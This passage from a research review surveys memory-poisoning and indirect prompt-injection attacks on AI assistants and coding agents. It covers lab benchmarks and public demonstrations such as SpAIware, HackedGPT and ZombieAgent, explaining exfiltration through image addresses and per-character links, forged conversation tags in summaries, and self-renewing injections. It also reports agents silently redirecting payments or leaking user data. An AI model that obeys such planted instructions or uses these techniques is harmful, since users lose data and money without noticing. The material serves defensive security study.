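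They then opened new sessions without the original documents and made new requests, half of them related to the false memory. For behavioural goals, a model that selected relevant memories retrieved the false one for 90–95% of related requests and 3–8% of unrelated ones. In the opening example, the brand preference would probably return when the user asked about coffee machines, but not when they asked for help with a letter.

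For agent actions, the same method retrieved 94–98% of the false memories for related requests and fewer than 20% for unrelated ones. Embedding search was far less selective. It returned only five memories from a store of 40 to 60, yet it included the false one for 98–99% of unrelated requests. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between any request for an agent to act and a memory about how an agent should work. The search also has no minimum standard for a match, so it always returns five memories.

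The models did not always use a retrieved memory. When the researchers put a false memory in the context of a related request, it influenced the answer in 42–85% of behavioural cases, depending on the model, and changed what the agent did or tried to do in 60–89% of agent-action cases. For unrelated requests, the rates were 0–6% and 6–17%. The paper's introduction describes the 60–89% range as a retrieval rate, but the results table shows that it is a rate of use.

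The behavioural figures include weak influence, because the judge used a four-point scale and counted every score above the lowest. Across related and unrelated requests combined, the false memory had some influence on 21.0–45.5% of answers and a strong influence on 16.0–38.0%.

Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the effect of relevance to personalisation. Models learn to use a person's preferences and circumstances to improve their answers, and a relevant false memory looks like that kind of information. The model can follow the memory and still do what the user asked, so the two do not appear to conflict.

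This may also explain why memories meant to leak data were usually among the hardest to get written but the most likely to take effect. When the models used the tool to write memories, every model wrote data-leak memories at one of the two lowest rates among five types of agent-action goal. Once stored, though, these memories had the highest rate of use. An instruction to send files somewhere may look suspicious in a document about something else but normal in the notes of an agent whose job includes sending files.

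### The attack from start to finish

For every model except DeepSeek, the researchers also followed the text actually saved in successful attacks through the later stages. When a model selected the memories, the end-to-end rates for related requests were 41.0–73.9% for behavioural goals and 3.0–66.0% for agent actions. For unrelated requests, the rates were at most 1.0% for behavioural goals and 5.0% for agent actions.

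The range for agent actions is wide because of one model. Sonnet's rate was 3.0%, which represents three successes in 100 attempts, while the other four models were between 60.0% and 66.0%. For behavioural goals, however, the attack succeeded more often on Sonnet than on GPT-5.4. The write, retrieval and activation rates show why:

GPT-5.4: 94.0% × 95.7% × 45.6% ≈ 41.0%

Claude Sonnet 4.6: 72.0% × 87.5% × 82.5% ≈ 52.0%

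GPT-5.4 saved more of the false memories than Sonnet did and retrieved more of those it saved, but they were much less likely to affect its answers. The write rate alone would make Sonnet look safer.

### Tests on live products

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on consumer websites, with 25 documents for each product. It created the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude and 22 on Kimi. It also succeeded in 16 of 25 attempts on Gemini, a result that appears only in an appendix.

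Claude's live result of 24 out of 25 is much higher than its controlled write rates of 64.2% and 6.5%, mainly because the researchers used only attacks that had already succeeded against the same model in the laboratory. Also, 19 of the 25 attacks had behavioural goals, where Claude was weaker. The live tests therefore show that attacks that succeed in the laboratory usually work on the real product too, not that 96% of new attacks on Claude would work. For behavioural goals, 18 of the 19 attacks worked on the live website. If attacks that failed in the laboratory would also fail there, Claude's live write rate for these goals would be about 61%.

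The researchers had built their laboratory versions of the products partly from leaked prompts. If the copies were accurate, they expected nearly every attack to succeed when repeated on the real products. The results for ChatGPT and Claude were close to this. Gemini sometimes replied that it could not form memories, although the feature was on, and sometimes reported saving a memory that did not appear in the user's list. Gemini's low figure may therefore reflect an unreliable memory feature as much as resistance to the attack. The tests checked only whether the product saved the memory, not whether it used the memory later.

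### GhostWriter and agents that save nearly everything

A sleeper attack on a chat assistant begins only when the user shares the document. An agent that monitors an inbox reads incoming messages without being asked, so an attacker only needs to send one. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests this situation with an attack called GhostWriter. In one example, an email falsely reports that a colleague has a new address, which the agent stores. When the user later asks the agent to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

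The researchers created 16 such scenarios, delivered by email or calendar invitation. They adapted five existing memory systems to work as office assistants and ran each with four models, most of them small or inexpensive. Before each attack, they reset the agent's memory to its state after a simulated working week of 32 ordinary emails and calendar events.

The agents saved the attacker's content in about 98% of attempts. Most of the systems store some version of everything they receive, so saving the attacker's message required no mistake by the model. Only Mem0 and ExpeL sometimes failed to save the attacker's content, because they transform the text first and sometimes lose the harmful part.

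The average activation rate was about 60%. Torres and colleagues describe this as the rate after retrieval, but elsewhere they attribute a low activation rate to low retrieval, so it is unclear whether the figure includes memories that were never retrieved. ExpeL, which treats memories as examples of past work instead of established facts, was the hardest system to affect, with activation rates of 28–63%. Yet a standard prompt injection from another benchmark succeeded against ExpeL 92% of the time and failed against most of the other systems. The activation rate was low for MemoryOS running on Llama 3.1 8B, partly because the agent struggled with the user's task itself.

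### Why the studies' rates cannot be ranked

| Study | What the researchers tested | Write rate | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Five models in one agent with memory and files | 77.4% | 64.6% of retrieved items had the intended effect |
| Dash and colleagues | Two agents running one model | 50.46% | 41.05% of saved instructions changed later behaviour |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Six models reading documents for a user, with a memory tool | 6.5–99.8% | 42–89% of false memories placed in the context of a related request had an effect |
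| Torres and colleagues | Five memory systems processing email and invitations, with four models | About 98% | About 60% activation |

The table's write rates for GhostWriter and MPBench aren't directly comparable, although GhostWriter's is about twice as high. The studies used different models, memory systems and attack texts, and they counted different things as a write. Torres and colleagues counted a write as successful if the harmful content survived anywhere in memory, so an agent that logs every message in full will have a write rate of 100%. Pulipaka and colleagues required a new memory with the meaning the attacker intended, and most assistants create one only if something prompts the model to save it.

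In a smaller test, Pulipaka and colleagues tried 20 phrasings of their attack on 30 examples. GPT-5.4 saved a memory 97.5% of the time when the planted text explicitly asked for one, but only 8.3% of the time when the text mentioned the false fact in passing. Torres and colleagues focused on emails that stated false facts or made polite requests. Their agents still saved nearly all of these emails, because the agents did not need a request to save what they read.

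The later stages are also hard to compare. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a memory can be retrieved without its full harmful content, or survive intact and never be retrieved. One study may count the first case as a successful retrieval, while another counts it as a failed write. Results also depend on the later request. MPBench always uses a related request, and Torres and colleagues chose requests that would trigger the false memory. Real users make many unrelated requests, for which Pulipaka and colleagues found much lower rates.

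In all of the studies, the attacker works through content that the agent reads and can't edit the agent's memory directly. This excludes some earlier attacks, such as MINJA, in which the attacker is a user who talks to the agent.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable, because researchers can change one part of the system and keep the rest the same. Dash and colleagues kept the model and changed the agent, which raised the average write rate from 34% to 67%. Pulipaka and colleagues kept the conversations and changed the manager, which raised it from 24% to 64%. In both cases, the developer's choice of memory software changed the write rate by a factor of about two or more, even though the model that talks to the user stayed the same.

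## How long stored instructions last and how they spread

The experiments described so far mostly test a false memory in a single session after the one that created it. But the business owner in the invoice example keeps billing customers, and the assistant keeps writing new memories. After a year, newer entries may have made the false preference harder to retrieve, or a dozen other entries may match it.

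### Persistence, propagation and activation

Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to follow planted text over many sessions, and they distinguish two ways it can return. In persistence, the application retrieves a memory entry from the session of the attack. In propagation, it retrieves a later entry that repeats the attacker's content, or an older entry that was harmless until the memory system rewrote it to include that content. Retrieval does not guarantee activation, because the agent may ignore the retrieved text.

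A stored instruction can spread without further work from the attacker. Suppose the assistant obeys the false preference and sends a copy of invoice 41 to the thief's address. When the session ends, the memory system records that the assistant billed the customer and sent a copy to that address. The next time the owner bills someone, the application may retrieve the preference, the record of invoice 41, or both. After a few more invoices, the accumulated records make sending these copies look like an established practice.

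The new records are also true, since the assistant did send those copies. Someone checking the memory for false statements would find the original preference but might approve the records that repeat it, and deleting the preference would leave those records in place.

MemoryDojo does not save retrieved memories again, so new copies can come only from the agent's messages, actions and tools. Depending on the memory system, 18–40% of the later sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one such copy, and this rose to 37–63% when the researchers optimised the attack text. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can look like a precedent and make the instruction more credible. This is plausible, but an agent that obeys more often also leaves more records, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

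### One poisoned tool result and many later sessions

MemoryDojo has 155 sequences of tasks, each with 3 to 60 sessions. In 93 of them, all the tasks belong to one of four areas: office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack. Another 31 mix the four areas, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of ordinary conversations.

The researchers add the attacker's text to a single tool result, usually in the first session, and then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. The text is meant to make the agent do something specific, such as transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna with five open-source memory systems.

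Yang and colleagues define two measures of the later effect:

- **Behavioural reach** is the share of sequences in which the agent does what the attacker wanted in at least one later session.
- **Task-level behavioural reach** is the share of all later sessions in which it does so.

A hypothetical test compares two memory systems on four sequences, each with ten later sessions. With the first system, the agent obeys the attacker in all ten later sessions of one sequence and never in the other three, so behavioural reach is 1/4 (25%) and task-level reach is 10/40 (25%). With the second, the agent obeys exactly once in every sequence, so behavioural reach is 4/4 (100%) but task-level reach is only 4/40 (10%).

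This contrast is milder in the real results. Graphiti had a higher share of affected sequences than Letta (24.7% against 16.7%), but about half the share of affected sessions (7.8% against 15.3%). The table covers the 93 single-area sequences. The retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which the system retrieved some of the planted content.

| Memory system | Retrieval rate | Sessions affected | Sequences affected | Sessions affected, optimised text | Sequences affected, optimised text |
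|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

### Why the five memory systems differ

With the unoptimised text, four of the five systems had an activation rate of 23–24%, meaning that the agent obeyed in that share of the sessions in which planted content came back. The share of all sessions affected therefore differed among those four almost entirely because some retrieved planted content more often than others.

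A-MEM saves each session as a note that can keep much of the original wording. It links related notes, so retrieving one also returns the notes linked to it. Memora extracts short facts but links them to the episodes they came from. In one run, a search returned 12 facts and did not match the poisoned episode, but a harmless fact was linked to that episode, so the application added the episode to the context. Both designs bring back a lot of original text and had retrieval rates above 85%.

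Graphiti also stores whole episodes, but its search returns only the relations it has extracted between people and things. In a banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text word for word, but the facts it returned did not include the instruction. Mem0 loses content earlier, when it extracts facts from the session. It saved some version of the attacker's text in only 61% of runs, while the others did so in at least 97%.

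Letta loads a block of core memory into every session and searches for older material. This design probably explains why it had few affected sequences but many affected sessions within them.

These comparisons cover complete products, so they don't isolate the effect of any one design choice. For example, A-MEM returned up to 5 notes per search, while Mem0 returned up to 20 facts. The results also depend on the model. With the same optimised text and an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the planted content in every later session, but the agent obeyed it in only 15% of them.

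### Attack text written for one memory system

Like Pulipaka and colleagues, the researchers had a model propose wordings and learn from failed attempts. They also gave this model a description of the memory system and, after each trial, the stage at which the attack had failed. The trials took place in a practice environment with different tasks and tools.

The improvement came at different stages in different systems. Mem0's write rate rose from 61% to 77%. Letta already saved nearly everything, but its activation rate rose from 24% to 64%. Graphiti changed least, presumably because better wording has little effect if the search never returns the stored instruction.

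Optimisation also moved the harm to later sessions. With the original text, the agent obeyed more often in the session where it first read the text than in later ones, but the optimised text reversed this pattern for all five memory systems. For Graphiti, the success rate in the first session fell from 23% to 4%, while the share of sequences affected later rose from 24.7% to 30.1%. A developer who monitored only the first session would have concluded that the attack had become much weaker.

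### Dilution by benign memories

In all of these runs, the assistant started with an empty memory, unlike one that someone has used for months. Yang and colleagues therefore reran the mixed sequences after loading about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation (roughly 500 messages). Each column below gives the result without the history, then with it.

| Memory system | Retrieval rate | Sessions affected | Sequences affected |
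|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

The results with an existing history are the strongest evidence that success rates from tests on an empty memory overstate the risk to an established user. The attacker's text was written to memory at nearly the same rate, but it had to compete with many other entries for retrieval. Letta showed the most striking change, from one of the highest rates of affected sessions in the earlier tests to no affected sessions in 124 runs with the history (31 sequences with four attack goals each). The researchers suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core memory.

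Timing seems to matter more for Letta than for the other systems. Without the history, Letta's share of affected sessions was about the same more than 30 sessions after the attack as in the first ten, while the share fell for the other four systems. When the researchers planted the optimised text halfway through the single-area sequences, Letta's share dropped from 46.3% to 6.7%, while Mem0's rose slightly, from 21.0% to 25.0%. A new Letta user may therefore be much more exposed than one whose core memory is already full of their own information.

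Dilution is still not a dependable defence, because Memora had at least one harmful action in 45% of sequences despite the history. The attacker planted text only once, and the optimisation always began with an empty memory. An attacker who optimised the text against full memories or planted it in several places might do better.

### Redirected decisions in completed tasks

A user who sees a finished task may have no reason to look for a false memory. *MemHarmBench* measures how often the task still appears intact after an attack. In one example, an expense record lists Northstar Travel as the recipient of a reimbursement, but an imported note contains an instruction to use Harbor Clearing in future summaries. The researchers remove the note, start a new session and ask for a routine summary. The agent produces a complete summary that lists Harbor Clearing as the recipient.

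The benchmark has 288 cases, made by combining 24 attack templates with 12 work settings. Its 12 attack goals cover harm to users, to the owners of a workspace or project, and to outsiders. The attack is indirect in 192 cases. The researchers ran every case three times on OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In eligible indirect cases, the stored rule redirected the later decision 59.38–76.39% of the time, depending on the agent and model. In an average of 55.71% of eligible episodes, the decision was redirected, the agent completed the task, and the record of its work showed no visible anomaly, such as a loop, a contradiction or repeated actions without progress. Someone who knew the correct recipient could still spot the wrong name.

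An episode was eligible only if the agent had retained the rule, so these percentages leave out attacks that failed at the writing stage. The published counts make it possible to include them, which lowers the range to about 49–63% of all exposures. It also removes an apparent difference between two of the systems:

OpenClaw with Gemini 2.5 Flash: 75.0% × 76.4% ≈ 57.3%

Claude Code with GPT-5: 91.7% × 62.5% ≈ 57.3%

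OpenClaw looks weaker if one considers only retained rules, but it retained fewer of them. Even the lower range probably overstates the risk from a document that an agent merely reads, because the first task asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention from the material, and the researchers make one further request if the agent saves nothing.

How well an attack stays hidden depends on its goal. When an attack changed a protected setting in a maintenance plan, 83% of eligible episodes produced a complete plan with the wrong setting and no anomaly. Attacks meant to disrupt operations or waste resources changed the decision in only 35% of cases, and 31% of the episodes had an anomaly. Changing how much work the agent does tends to leave traces, whereas the rest of the work stays the same when only one value changes.

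A smaller test on Claude Code measured how quickly stored rules lost their effect. The researchers made the later request immediately, after two unrelated sessions, or after four. Among rules that the agent had initially retained, the attack success rate after four sessions fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini. For each model, nine attacks that worked immediately failed after four sessions, while three did the reverse.

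### Summaries that replace a long history

Dilution works because a search can pass over a bad entry. It doesn't protect an application that replaces a long history with a summary, because the application puts the whole summary into the context and leaves out the original conversation. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each later summary builds on the previous one and can only lose more information. That information may include the tool result that would have shown where a false claim came from.

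A summary can mislead an agent even without an attacker. The model that writes the summary may add its own guesses, and the agent can't tell them from established facts. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of those runs, the agent took that action to carry out a specific entry in the summary.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested deliberate attacks on nine coding agents. Five convert the conversation into one block of plain text before summarising it, so the labels that show who is speaking become ordinary text that an attacker can imitate. In 87–100% of tests on these agents, the summary presented approval written by the attacker as the user's own. The rate was 0% for the other four agents, which keep each speaker's role as separate data.

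When Dabirsiaghi summarised 54 conversations five times in a row, every planted false claim that appeared in the first summary was still in the fifth. A planted rule to leave a certain file alone was nearly as effective as one the user had given. The agent's plan avoided the file in 92% of cases with the planted rule, 98% with the user's rule, and 6% with no rule.

Whether the agent took more dangerous actions depended on how much else the summary contained. After a planted approval, the agent ran the attacker's command in all five runs when the conversation was about 26,000 tokens long, but in two of five at 263,000 tokens, although the approval reached the summary every time. Genuine approvals had the same results, so the agent had apparently become more cautious about the command without recognising the forgery. Five runs per condition are too few to give a precise rate.

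*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) also found that longer sessions generally did not remove planted details from summaries. One reason is that developers want summaries to be accurate. Claude Code's default summarising prompt instructs the model to keep names and numbers exactly, and when a small model wrote the summary, the attacker's account number survived in 26 of 40 banking tests. Leading models usually flagged planted instructions as suspicious but rarely flagged planted data, such as an account number in an ordinary-looking notice.

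The same researchers recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the software inserted every one as a user message. Codex is one of the four agents that resisted Dabirsiaghi's attack, because its summaries still attributed the planted text to a document. But the model receives the summary as a whole in the position that normally holds the user's own words.

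These experiments mostly concern one long conversation. The same errors reach later sessions if the application saves the summary and loads it again.

### What corrects itself and what renews itself

A model might reject some false content without outside help. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, tested this with false facts, preferences, instructions and personas (such as talking like a pirate). A persistent semantic entity is hidden state attached to a name, such as a tool's name. An event can activate this state and carry it into other contexts.

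Wang planted the content in a conversation, added unrelated turns, and then checked whether it still affected the answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, preferences and instructions still worked in all ten runs after ten turns. Personas worked in nine runs at first but in only one after ten turns, and false facts never worked. Results were less consistent in a longer test on three other models. The table shows how many of five runs were affected at the start and after 20 turns.

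| Planted content | Qwen2.5-coder 3B | Qwen2.5-coder 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 0 → 5 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 |
| Preference | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| Instruction | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 5 |
| Persona | 5 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 3 → 5 |

Only preferences behaved the same way on every model. In three of the twelve combinations, the content had no effect at first but affected every run by turn 20, so a test immediately after the attack would have missed the effect. The abstract on the conference website overstates these results by saying that false facts correct themselves and that personas do not fade.

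Wang's results appear to conflict with those of Xie and colleagues, whose attacks succeeded more often with false facts than with false preferences. The kind of fact probably explains the difference. Wang used claims that contradict common knowledge, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon, which a model may be able to correct from its training. An assistant's memory mostly holds facts that a model could not have learned in training, such as a colleague's email address, so self-correction is unlikely to help with them. Wang's samples were also small, and the tests ran over turns of one conversation, not over stored sessions.

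Asking a model to check its own answer was unreliable when the false content remained in its context. The share of affected answers stayed at 75% for GPT-4o-mini, rose from 70% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4, and fell from 100% to 55% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A separate call to the model, without the false content, reduced the problem on all eight models Wang tested, but the reduction ranged from 20% to 79%.

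False content can also have more effect as it passes between agents. Wang set up a chain of four agents, each using GPT-4o-mini, and planted false content only in the first. The first agent's output was affected in 40 of 100 runs, and the last agent's in 75. In at least 38 runs, the first agent's output seemed clean but a later agent's did not, so checking only the first agent's output would have missed those runs.

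An attacker can also write text that renews itself. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from MemoryDojo, tested this on agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. Some agents have a rolling memory that drops the oldest text to make room for new text, so ordinary injections disappeared from it once enough new material had arrived. The self-renewing injection made the agent return to the attacker's web page as it worked, and each visit put a fresh copy into memory. The injection was still there after more than 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. It relies on the web page to persist, so it should stop renewing itself if the page goes offline or the developer blocks access to it.

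For a searchable memory of 3,000 entries, the researchers attached the instruction to sentences on many common subjects so that unrelated requests would retrieve it. After 300 tasks designed to lead the agent to the malicious page, the memory held about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the application retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated request, about 23 were malicious. This is far more exposure than MemoryDojo's single tool result, so the two success rates measure different risks.

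The attack's success rate depended heavily on how the agent saved its experience. It was about 77% when memory kept the raw history, about 12% when the agent saved written reflections, and about 3–15% when it saved refined lessons. *Zombie Agents* attributes the drop to the memory system sometimes discarding long, prompt-like text as noise. In Dabirsiaghi's tests, the rule that survived five rounds of summarising was short and resembled something a user might say, so an attacker who expects the memory system to condense text has a reason to write that way.

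## Persistent attacks on products in use

Most of the experiments described so far ran on laboratory copies of assistants and agents. For products that people use, there are three levels of evidence. A demonstration is an attack that researchers carry out on a product using their own accounts or test systems. An attempt in the wild is an attack that someone aims at real users for their own ends, whether or not it works. A confirmed harm is a real user's loss or bad decision that investigators can trace to something an attacker stored.

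| Date | Product | What the attacker stored, or tried to store | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | ChatGPT (SpAIware) | A memory that leaked later chats | Demonstration |
| February 2025 | Gemini | False facts about the user | Demonstration |
| August 2025 | Windsurf, a coding agent | A memory that leaked later chats | Demonstration |
| October 2025 | Amazon Bedrock Agents | An instruction inside a session summary | Demonstration |
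| November 2025 | ChatGPT (HackedGPT) | A memory that leaked later chats | Demonstration |
| December 2025 | ChatGPT (ZombieAgent) | Two rules about email and private information | Demonstration |
| February 2026 | Several assistants ("Summarize with AI" links) | Claims that a company is a trusted source | Attempts in the wild |
| May 2026 | Coding agents (TrapDoor) | Instructions in project files | Attempt in the wild |
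| October 2026 | Codex | Instructions in the Downloads folder | Attempt in the wild, blocked |
| November 2026 | Claude's memory stores | Commands from an attacker with a stolen key | Demonstration |

The promotional links are the only attempts in the table aimed at an assistant's memory, and nobody has shown that they changed a user's results.

### Three leaks through ChatGPT's memory

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that one web page could make ChatGPT leak what its user typed from then on. The attack, which he called SpAIware, combined two weaknesses. He described it in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red.

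One vulnerability leaked user data through images. When a reply includes an image from an outside server, the user's app requests the image, and whoever runs the server can read anything in the image's address. An attacker can inject an instruction for the model to put the user's data in that address. Rehberger reported this in April 2023, and in December OpenAI began checking image addresses before displaying the images. But the check ran in the app, and only the web version had it, so the iOS app stayed exposed. The macOS and Android apps later launched with the same vulnerability.

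The other weakness was that text on a web page could make ChatGPT save a memory. In an earlier Embrace The Red post, *ChatGPT*, Rehberger wrote that one way of doing this through web browsing did not always work but had succeeded at least two or three times. OpenAI closed his May 2024 report as a model safety issue, not a security problem.

In June he sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined the two. A web page the user asked about made ChatGPT save an instruction to include such an image in its replies. ChatGPT loaded this memory into every new conversation, so the macOS app kept sending the user's messages and ChatGPT's answers to Rehberger's server through an invisible image. OpenAI closed the leak in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247 of the app, but web pages could still write to memory.

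In *Trust No AI* (2024), Rehberger reports that a poisoned memory could make ChatGPT keep contacting a central server for new instructions, much as conventional malware does. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, cites a later paper on SpAIware by Manuel Herrador and Rehberger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses SpAIware as a worked example in a formal analysis and concludes that the attack breaks the assumption that a new session starts clean. The new session begins with an empty context, but loading the memory puts the attacker's text back while the app is still allowed to display images.

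By 2025, OpenAI was using a separate model to read web pages, with no access to the user's memories or conversation. *HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, showed a way around this separation. A malicious page made the browsing model end its answer with an instruction to ChatGPT. ChatGPT then read the instruction as part of its own conversation and saved a memory.

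The researchers got data out through Bing links, because OpenAI's address check always accepted links to bing.com, including the ones Bing uses to redirect people to other sites. They had Bing index a page for each letter of the alphabet, and ChatGPT then spelled out private information by displaying the matching links in order. Tenable demonstrated the memory attack on GPT-4o and found that several of its other attacks still worked on GPT-5. It worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws.

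Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes another route, which Zvika Babo reported to OpenAI in September 2025. (It is unrelated to the *Zombie Agents* experiments on self-renewing injections.) By then, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had used a connected app such as Gmail. It had also stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses and from opening an attacker's addresses if they came from memory.

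The first of these restrictions worked in only one direction, because ChatGPT could still read its memory and then open Gmail. Babo used a shared file to plant two rules. Under the first, whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT would look for an email with a certain subject and follow the instructions in it. Under the second, it would save any sensitive information the user shared. The email contained a web address for each character, and ChatGPT leaked data one character at a time by opening the matching addresses unaltered. Radware also showed that an attacker could change a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025, almost twelve weeks after the report.

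OpenAI's repairs mainly blocked the routes by which data could leave. This was a reasonable priority because ordinary software can check a web address much more easily than it can judge whether a memory is true. But the repairs do little against a memory that misleads the user or leaks data through a normal task. The false preference in the invoice example needs no hidden image to leak data, because sending invoices is part of the assistant's job.

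In 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues could still plant false memories in the live ChatGPT product. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's main memory system in June of that year, so the demonstrations from 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed on the current system.

### Gemini, Windsurf and Amazon Bedrock

Google's Gemini generally didn't use its memory tool while processing an outside document. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got around this by delaying the memory write. His document made Gemini's summary include a condition, followed by a harmless question to the user. The user's answer met the condition, and Gemini treated the write as the user's request. It saved that Rehberger was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat, and it used the false age when he asked how old he was.

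Dash and colleagues later tested OpenClaw and found that it saved commands set to run after a "yes" far more often than commands set to run immediately. Rehberger reported no success rate for his demonstration.

Rehberger reported the memory attack in December 2024, more than a year after he had reported the delaying technique. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, though its product team could still decide to fix the problem. Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could catch the false entry. Rehberger objected that the effect on an individual could still be serious. According to Techzine, Google had responded to earlier attacks of this kind by restricting the links Gemini could display, but had not dealt with the delayed trigger.

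In 2025 Rehberger repeated the SpAIware attack on Windsurf's coding agent, which saved memories without asking the user. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* describes an instruction hidden in a comment in a source code file. When a developer asked the agent to analyse the file, the agent saved a memory that leaked details of later conversations through an invisible image. Rehberger told Windsurf on 30 May 2025. The company acknowledged the report within days but ignored his follow-up questions, and he published after three months. Windsurf then promised fixes but gave no date. Some competing agents, including Devin and Manus, already suggested memories to the user instead of saving them automatically.

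In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a different kind of state, the session summaries stored by Amazon Bedrock Agents. Developers use this service to build their own agents. If they turn on memory, a model summarises each session when it ends, and the service adds the summary to the agent's instructions in that user's later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

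The researchers built a travel assistant that could book trips and read web pages. They used Amazon's default prompts and its Nova Premier model, and gave each user a separate memory. The attacker only had to persuade a user to give the assistant a link. The linked page contained hidden text with forged copies of the tags that mark where a conversation begins and ends. These tags made the attacker's instruction appear to the summarising model to be outside the conversation, among the developer's instructions. An invented exchange further down repeated the instruction. Dabirsiaghi found a similar weakness in coding agents that turn a conversation into plain text before summarising it.

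Nothing looked wrong in the first session because the hidden text targeted the summary and was unrelated to the user's question. The summary then listed the attacker's instruction under a made-up topic. When the user returned several days later and booked a trip, the assistant made the booking correctly but also put the details into a web address and opened it, which sent them to the attacker's server.

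Unit 42 had left Bedrock's guardrails off, and it does not consider the result a vulnerability in the platform. Amazon said its guardrail against prompt attacks protects effectively against them. Unit 42 agreed that this guardrail and an optional check on user input can mitigate its attack. The risk to a travel company therefore depends on whether its developers switched these protections on, and the demonstration doesn't show how many developers do this.

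### Companies that want to be remembered

Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services, and most looked like marketing. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The links Microsoft found contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the best source on some subject. The most aggressive prompts also included passages of advertising copy. All the links came from real businesses, one of which sold security products. Free software generates the buttons, and its promoters describe it as a way to build a presence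 in AI memory.

The assistant receives these prompts as the user's own message, so they don't have to get past the boundary between outside text and the user's words. Tenable separately found that ChatGPT automatically submitted the text in such a link. The user also gets the summary they wanted, so they have little reason to look at the rest of the request.

Microsoft's count is good evidence that companies are trying this. It probably misses some of them, since a button that nobody emailed would not appear in email traffic. But the researchers counted different prompts, not the people who received or clicked them, so the 50 prompts could have reached a few people or a great many. Microsoft gives security teams a search that finds employees who clicked, but it doesn't report how many people did.

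The later stages are just as uncertain. Microsoft says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but it doesn't say how often a claim was saved in any of them. It also doesn't measure how often a saved claim came back or whether it changed a recommendation. Its account of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical, as are its examples about investments and child safety.

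Laboratory results can't fill the gap. In tests by Xie and colleagues, false facts succeeded far more often than attempts to bias a choice, but Pulipaka and colleagues found that false preferences often influenced answers to related questions. A promotional prompt can contain both factual claims and an attempt to bias a choice, as when it lists a product's features and asks the assistant to favour the company.

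Microsoft has added protections to its Copilot assistant, including filters for known injection patterns and a page where users can view and delete saved memories. In several cases, Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

### Instructions in coding agents' project files

Criminals have shown more interest in coding agents, which can install software and often have access to passwords and keys. If an agent loads a rule file from the folder it is working in, an attacker can put instructions in that file instead of getting the agent to save a memory. In May 2026 the security company Socket reported TrapDoor, a campaign that used malicious packages and planted instructions in coding agents' project files.

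A later case shows how such a file can affect sessions in other folders. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. OpenAI's coding agent Codex reads files with that name as instructions if it trusts the folder. This one was in the Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without the user's permission, though nobody knows how it got there. It contained instructions to install a malicious package, but Forever's software stopped the installation.

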